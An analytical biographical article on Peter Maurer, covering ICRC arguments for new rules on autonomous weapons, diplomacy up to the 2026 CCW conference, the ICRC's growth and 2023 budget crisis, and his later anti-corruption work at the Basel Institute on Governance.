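One objection to new rules is that existing law is enough. Some states considered national measures sufficient, and Maurer said that international humanitarian law (IHL) applies to every weapon, including new ones. The ICRC also accepted that IHL already prohibits some unpredictable weapons, because it bans any weapon that by nature can't distinguish between soldiers and civilians. A treaty would mainly confirm the law on this point, although it would help states agree on which weapons the ban covers. The case for new rules is stronger for weapons that target people. The ICRC thought these would be very hard to use lawfully, but it did not claim that existing law forbids all of them.

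Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could be more precise and comply with the law better than humans do. The ICRC answered that humans use both kinds of weapon, so the right comparison is between people attacking targets they have chosen and people attacking targets they have not. It concluded that autonomy makes targeting less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit. The comparison is fair, but "precise" has two meanings here. A missile may land exactly on the object its software selected and still hit something the user never wanted to destroy. The ICRC's conclusion is also based on reasoning about how the weapons work, not on casualty counts. The answer probably depends on what a commander would have used instead, and an autonomous weapon could compare better with an artillery barrage than with a drone flown by a careful operator.

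Another objection is that there is too little evidence of harm to justify a treaty. The ICRC responded to it in *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to the expert group that is dated March 2021, though its contents suggest March 2022. The statement compared the new weapons to landmines, which also go off without anyone choosing the victim and whose harm to civilians is well documented. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and a majority later banned anti-personnel mines. The comparison works well for the basic problem of a weapon that its target sets off. It is less convincing about the scale of the harm, because a mine can't tell a soldier from a child, and supporters of autonomous weapons hope that better sensors will allow those weapons to do so.

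There was some evidence from the battlefield, but it was ambiguous. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 drew attention to a UN expert panel's report on fighting in Libya in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The passage describes what the weapons could do but does not establish that any of them selected a human target by itself.

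Some states preferred principles or political commitments to a treaty. The ICRC doubted that these would be precise enough for states to know which weapons others consider illegal, or would give them much confidence that everyone would comply. It also pointed to eight years of talks in Geneva that had left basic questions unresolved. But states that can't agree on principles will hardly find it easier to agree on a treaty, and a treaty does little about countries that refuse to join.

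### Diplomacy after Maurer

Maurer stopped speaking for the ICRC on autonomous weapons when his presidency ended in 2022. According to a workshop report by the Council of Delegates (2022), a meeting of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, his proposals had won significant support among states and experts. The ICRC is part of the Movement, so this assessment was not independent, but later events partly support it.

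In October 2023 his successor, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a joint appeal to world leaders. Their *Joint call* kept the combination of bans and restrictions and asked states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. It was blunter than Maurer about machine learning, and described letting such software control an autonomous weapon as "an unacceptably dangerous proposition".

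By May 2025 the expert group in Geneva had a draft text, which Spoljaric (2025) considered a sound basis for negotiations in *Preserving human control over the use of force*. She also raised two risks that Maurer's speech had not addressed: the spread of these weapons to armed groups and their use by police. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) published another position paper, which describes the weapons in nearly the same terms as Maurer had.

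With the deadline approaching and no negotiations under way, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans autonomously, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. In the full text, published by the ICRC, they asked states to use the CCW's next review conference, that November, to move to negotiations. Spoljaric repeated the demand for action in a statement that the ICRC published on 12 November, just before the conference opened, urging states in its title to ensure that the future of warfare is "not handed over to machines".

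The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The CCW's 128 member states agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Some formal meetings had already been cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. One diplomat whose country favoured new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse".

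The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which Maurer had asked the same forum for five years earlier. His distinction between weapons to ban and weapons to restrict has had more success than his timetable. Thoeni expects the coming talks to work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can only regulate, and Cordula Droege of the ICRC stressed that the organization was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons, in The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026). Maurer can't take all the credit, because many states, campaigners and scientists had been arguing for similar rules.

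The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, including those with the most advanced weapons. Some observers and former military officers therefore want states to consider a process outside it. The ban on anti-personnel mines is an encouraging precedent, since a majority of states adopted it without waiting for the others to agree. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come sooner and be stricter than anything Russia or the United States would sign, but it would not bind either country.

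## Growth, the 2022 handover and Maurer's later work

When Maurer left the ICRC at the end of September 2022, it was spending about two and a half times as much as when he joined ten years earlier. Former officials had complained for years about this growth and about his seat on the WEF board, but few outsiders noticed until spring 2023, when the ICRC ran short of money and began to lay off staff.

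### How much the ICRC grew

Published figures for the ICRC's growth vary because they measure different things. At the start of each year, the ICRC asks donors to fund its initial budget. It raises the budget if a war breaks out or gets worse, and donors pay while the work is under way.

| Million Swiss francs | 2012 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested at the start of the year | 1,150 | about 2,400 |
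| Final budget | about 1,180 | 2,840 |
| Spent, field plus headquarters | 1,110 | 2,780 |
| Received from donors | 1,013 | 2,450 |

The ICRC's *Appeals Overview 2020* (2020) gives the initial budget for 2012, and *Annual report 2012*, by the then director of operations, Pierre Krähenbühl (2013), gives the changes made during that year. Spending in 2012 comes from the ICRC's *Gastos y financiación correspondientes a 2012* (2013), a summary in Spanish, and contributions come from the audited accounts in the ICRC's *Finance and Administration*. The figures for 2022 are from the ICRC's *Facts and Figures* (2023). For 2012 the ICRC also gave a lower spending total of 1,054 million francs, after subtracting overheads that the simple sum counts twice. Its 2022 total is a simple sum, so the table uses simple sums for both years.

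Most of the ICRC's growth came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its initial budget rose by 2% in 2013 and 21% in 2015, and had reached 2,162 million francs by 2020. In 2022 the ICRC added 438 million francs to that year's initial budget for Ukraine, food shortages in parts of Africa, and Afghanistan.

The staff figures are less certain. The ICRC had 22,562 staff in 2022, and its *Annual Report 2019* gives around 18,800 for 2019. For 2012, CounterPunch's *The Red Cross in Crisis* gives 15,600, while an ICRC release reposted by Pagadian Frontline (2012) gives 12,000 in the field. Headquarters staff may not account for the whole difference. From the higher 2012 figure, staff numbers grew by about 45%, far less than spending.

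Assistance such as food, water and medical care took 70% of field spending in 2022. Protection, which includes prison visits and the search for missing people, took 16%. A food convoy costs much more than a prison visit, so the smaller share for protection doesn't prove that the ICRC neglected prisoners.

### The case for growth

Maurer argued that the ICRC grew because wars did. The number of people worldwide who needed aid rose from around 140 million in 2013 to 340 million ten years later, according to Swissinfo's *Funding gap*. The ICRC's spending grew by about the same proportion. But many other agencies help the same people, so it isn't clear from these totals how much of the extra work the ICRC should have taken on.

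The figures for single countries are more convincing. Afghanistan was the ICRC's largest operation in 2012, at 86 million francs, and cost 191 million in 2022. Spending in Syria rose from 39 million to 179 million. Ukraine was not among the ten largest operations in 2012 but was the largest in 2022, at 382 million, although it accounts for at most a quarter of the total increase in field spending.

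Krähenbühl reported that the ICRC was also one of the few agencies that managed sustained work in northern Mali and Syria in 2012. It helped the hospital in Gao, in northern Mali, keep operating and, with the Mali Red Cross, gave food to over half a million people. In Syria it worked with the Syrian Arab Red Crescent on both sides of the front line, but it had no access to Syrian prisoners that year. In Sudan it could not get into South Kordofan or Blue Nile.

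Patricia Danzi, who heads the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation, made the same case for the ICRC in the agency's *10 years on the humanitarian frontline* (2022). She is a former ICRC regional director, so her support is not surprising. MOPAN, a network of donors that assesses international organisations, later credited the ICRC with "unmatched, substantial humanitarian impact" in recent years.

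Access is a good reason to expand near the front line but a weaker one to take on work that other agencies can do. Maurer gave a different reason for that work in *Interview with Peter Maurer*, which the International Review published as he left office. He said that wars now last for decades and wear down water systems, hospitals and economies as well as killing people. He therefore wanted to connect emergency aid to development, peace and climate work, and to find money for it beyond the usual government grants. He firmly rejected the charge that this would turn the ICRC into a development organisation.

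The ICRC's list of tasks did grow under Maurer. The first Assembly seminar he attended, in 2012, dealt with violence that falls short of armed conflict, such as fighting between gangs. The briefing file for his last trip to New York as president covered twenty-five issues. His critics would have agreed with his remark that "with a rapidly growing list of issues, the word 'priorities' feels somewhat misplaced."

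Some of those critics thought the ICRC was becoming a second UN. One former official, who did not belong to the G-25, thought the old ICRC was dead and a bureaucratic monster had replaced it. Maurer sped up the expansion, but Forsythe found that much of it had begun before him, in some cases soon after the Cold War.

### The handover

In November 2021 the Assembly elected Mirjana Spoljaric Egger to succeed Maurer. Born in Croatia in 1971, she studied philosophy, economics and international law in Basel and Geneva and joined the Swiss foreign ministry in 2000. She worked in Cairo and New York, spent two years in Amman as an adviser at the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, and from 2012 ran the ministry's division for the UN and other international organisations. In 2018 she moved to the UN Development Programme to head its bureau for Europe and the former Soviet states.

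Mirjana Spoljaric Egger took office on 1 October 2022 as the first woman to lead the ICRC. Like Maurer and Kellenberger, she had made a career in the Swiss foreign service, but she came to the job from the UN rather than directly from the ministry.

### The crisis of 2023

The ICRC carried a deficit of about 140 million francs from 2022 into 2023. It had asked donors for 2.8 billion, its largest appeal ever, but soon expected to receive much less. Robert Mardini, still its director-general, warned that the shortfall could reach 700 million, according to Swissinfo's *ICRC fears unprecedented deficit amid Ukraine war*. On 30 March the Assembly approved cuts of 430 million francs over 2023 and early 2024 (ICRC, 2023).

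The ICRC first expected to cut 1,500 jobs and close 20 sites. Swissinfo reported that it then raised the figures to 1,800 jobs and 26 of its 350 sites, and that Swiss public radio estimated a hiring freeze and a shortage of postings could bring the number of people affected to around 3,000. The ICRC planned to close its delegations in Mauritania, Malaysia and Greece, and it reduced its cash payments to people in need.

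In June the ICRC was still 400 million francs short, even with the smaller budget. By December the planned job losses had reached 4,000 over two years. The 2024 budget was 2.1 billion francs, for a staff of about 18,500, according to Swissinfo's *Red Cross in black after 'drastic' cuts*. Spoljaric said the finances had "stabilised", with help from donors, including a one-off 50 million francs from Switzerland. The budget and staff were now slightly smaller than in 2019 or 2020, so the cuts had undone about four or five of the ten years of growth.

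### Who or what was to blame?

The ICRC blamed several pledges that were lower than it had expected at the end of 2022, and higher costs in the last quarter, partly caused by inflation. Maurer had left by then, which counts in his favour, but most of the programmes that cost too much had begun under him.

But in March 2023 about 2,500 employees, more than a tenth of the staff, signed an open letter to Mardini calling for an international audit. They blamed previous executives for a "budgetary drift" and thought that the ICRC had become too big and lost sight of its core work. Forsythe told the newspaper *Le Temps* that the ICRC needed to restore internal checks, starting with the governing board, which had weakened during Maurer's presidency. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Nebraska in the News* (2023) summarises the interview.

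Donors gave the ICRC more than twice as much in 2022 as in 2012. The problem was that the ICRC had counted on even more. Its explanation is therefore true, but it leaves open whether that expectation was sensible.

The ICRC had long tended to spend more than donors gave. In 2012, when Maurer had been president for only six months, field operations cost 51 million francs more than donors gave for them. That was about 5% of field spending, and the deficit of 140 million was about 5% of everything the ICRC spent in 2022, though the two gaps don't measure quite the same thing. The ICRC covered the first with money left over from earlier years, and in 2013 donors gave far more. Ten years later it had no such reserve for its operations, and it owed Switzerland money from a pandemic loan of 200 million francs.

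The ICRC's funding had also become less flexible. In 2012, 40% of it came with few or no conditions on where it could be spent. By 2022 the share had fallen to 30%, against a target of 40%. Money given for Ukraine could not cover a deficit in Somalia, and Mardini said in 2023 that Ukraine was the only one of the ten largest operations with good funding prospects. This supports the ICRC's complaint about donors. It also supports the staff's position, because managers had kept large programmes going elsewhere without secure funding.

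The ICRC defended its 2023 budget as only 0.3% above what it had carried out in 2022. But the field budget was 19% higher than the original plan for 2022, according to an ICRC text reposted by DevelopmentAid. The ICRC had in effect made a year of emergency spending its new baseline. Maurer may not have made that decision. The ICRC (2012) published its appeal for 2013 in December, and if the Assembly followed the same calendar in 2022, it approved the 2023 budget under Spoljaric. Mardini served under both presidents.

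The charge of weak oversight is plausible but hard to check. The president chairs the Assembly, the board meant to supervise him. The ICRC's *The Assembly* describes an Audit Commission that helps the board oversee the organisation, but the commission's existence is little evidence of how hard it pressed Maurer. The problem may be older than his presidency, since Sommaruga, who led the ICRC until 1999, had talked about a "weak" Assembly.

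Swissinfo reported that after the crisis Spoljaric called an external audit "necessary" and said an independent assessment of financial management was under way. The ICRC (2024) then announced a new chief financial officer, Marc Rivers, from private industry. These steps suggest that the new leaders thought the controls needed work, but do not show who was at fault.

Maurer defended the growth in Budapest in April 2023, a few weeks after the Assembly approved the cuts. A host pointed out that the budget had risen by 50% in his first four years and asked how he had done it. He answered that needs had grown exponentially and that he had urged traditional donors to pay for more humanitarian work. According to Hungarian Conservative's *Peter Maurer on the Art of Navigating the Waters of Diplomacy* (2023), he called the bigger budget a story of failure, not success, because an aid organisation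 grows when diplomacy has failed. This explains reasonably well why the ICRC grew, but it does not address the deficit or the board.

Maurer had seen the risk some years earlier, when he told an ICRC blog that the widening gap between needs and the money the ICRC could raise had made him look for new forms of finance, such as the impact bond. His critics wanted the organisation to take on fewer tasks instead. The search for new finance had limited success, and in 2022 governments and the European Commission still provided 80% of contributions. In the exit interview he also said that such a large organisation needed controls, even if they frustrated staff who had joined to help people.

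On this evidence, inflation and disappointing pledges probably explain the timing of the crisis, and expansion on uncertain funding explains much of its size. Maurer shares responsibility for the expansion with the Assembly, two directors-general and the donors who encouraged it. Forsythe was more worried about disagreement over what the ICRC should do than about the deficit, which he did not think threatened its existence. In his book, he recommends trimming some of the ICRC's work on urban violence and irregular migration, and considers its "early recovery" programmes, which help people earn a living again after an emergency, unsustainable in their present form.

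The ICRC has since had to shrink again. Its Assembly set a 2026 budget of 1.8 billion francs, 17% less than in 2025, with about 2,900 fewer positions. The ICRC attributed the cuts to falling contributions. The United States and other large donors had reduced their support, according to Firstpost's *Red Cross to cut 2,900 jobs, reduce budget as donors withdraw support* (2025).

It would be unfair to blame Maurer for the new cut, because he had been gone for three years and Spoljaric had already cut the organisation back. The cut does show how much the ICRC depends on a few governments, whoever runs it. But it doesn't clear Maurer of blame for 2023, because managers can plan badly even when donors are unreliable.

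Several records would help settle the matter. The audited accounts for 2014 to 2022 would show when the cushion disappeared. Comparing internal forecasts from 2021 and 2022 with the pledges donors had made would show whether the ICRC was unlucky or too optimistic. The minutes of the Assembly and its Audit Commission would be the most useful, because they could show whether anyone warned Maurer and what he did about it, but the Assembly's papers will stay closed for decades. The full independent assessment of financial management might give an answer sooner.

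### The Basel Institute on Governance

On 25 November 2021, the day the ICRC announced Spoljaric's election, the Basel Institute on Governance announced its next president in *Peter Maurer to succeed Mark Pieth as President of the Basel Institute* (2021). Pieth, a Swiss professor, had founded the Institute in 2003 in association with the University of Basel. It had about 120 staff when Maurer became president of its board in October 2022. Its staff help governments trace and recover stolen money, advise companies on how to avoid bribery, and work against the corruption behind environmental crime. The board guides strategy, and an executive director runs the organisation.

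Maurer explained the move in the Basel Institute on Governance's *Peter Maurer on corruption, sustainable development and joining the Basel Institute*. At the ICRC he had helped people survive wars and other emergencies, and now he wanted to work on some of the causes. He argued that corruption takes money from hospitals and schools and makes people distrust the state. He also warned that aid can make corruption worse when donors pour it into a country with little oversight.

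In April 2024, the managing director, Gretta Fenner, died suddenly after leading the Institute for nearly two decades. Maurer took charge until Elizabeth Andersen started as executive director in early 2025.

He has often promoted what the Institute calls Collective Action, in which companies in the same market agree on standards against bribery. A firm that refuses to pay bribes on its own may lose contracts to one that pays, but if its competitors also refuse, it loses much less business. Any of them can still gain by cheating, so such agreements probably work best where companies also risk prosecution.

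In a speech published in February 2025, after a meeting hosted by Liechtenstein, Maurer said that large new funds for renewable energy and climate projects attract bribery over land, permits and carbon credits, and that law enforcement and environmental agencies hardly cooperate. He announced studies of the corruption risks in lithium mining in Ukraine and nickel mining in Indonesia.

By July 2026 he was more worried about the United States. In a foreword to the annual report for 2025, he and Andersen wrote that the US government had closed most of its international anti-corruption programmes and given lower priority to prosecuting foreign bribery. They feared that companies would go back to competing through bribes, and recommended Collective Action as one response. The Institute had also argued in two working papers that governments should spend some of the money from foreign bribery settlements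 on anti-corruption reforms.

According to the foreword, the Institute contributed to the return of a record 65.2 million dollars to partner countries in 2025, and started programmes with new governments in Ghana, Bangladesh, Madagascar and Sri Lanka. The dollar figure is the Institute's own, and its role is limited to contributing because only courts and governments can order the return of stolen money. Maurer's part in these results is hard to judge, as he chairs the board and does not run the cases.

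The Basel Institute on Governance also lists him as a director of Zurich Insurance and a member of the advisory council of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London. Both roles appear to be current, since the Basel Institute's profile of him carried news from July 2026. Hungarian Conservative still described him as a member of the WEF's board in April 2023, but the profile does not mention that seat.
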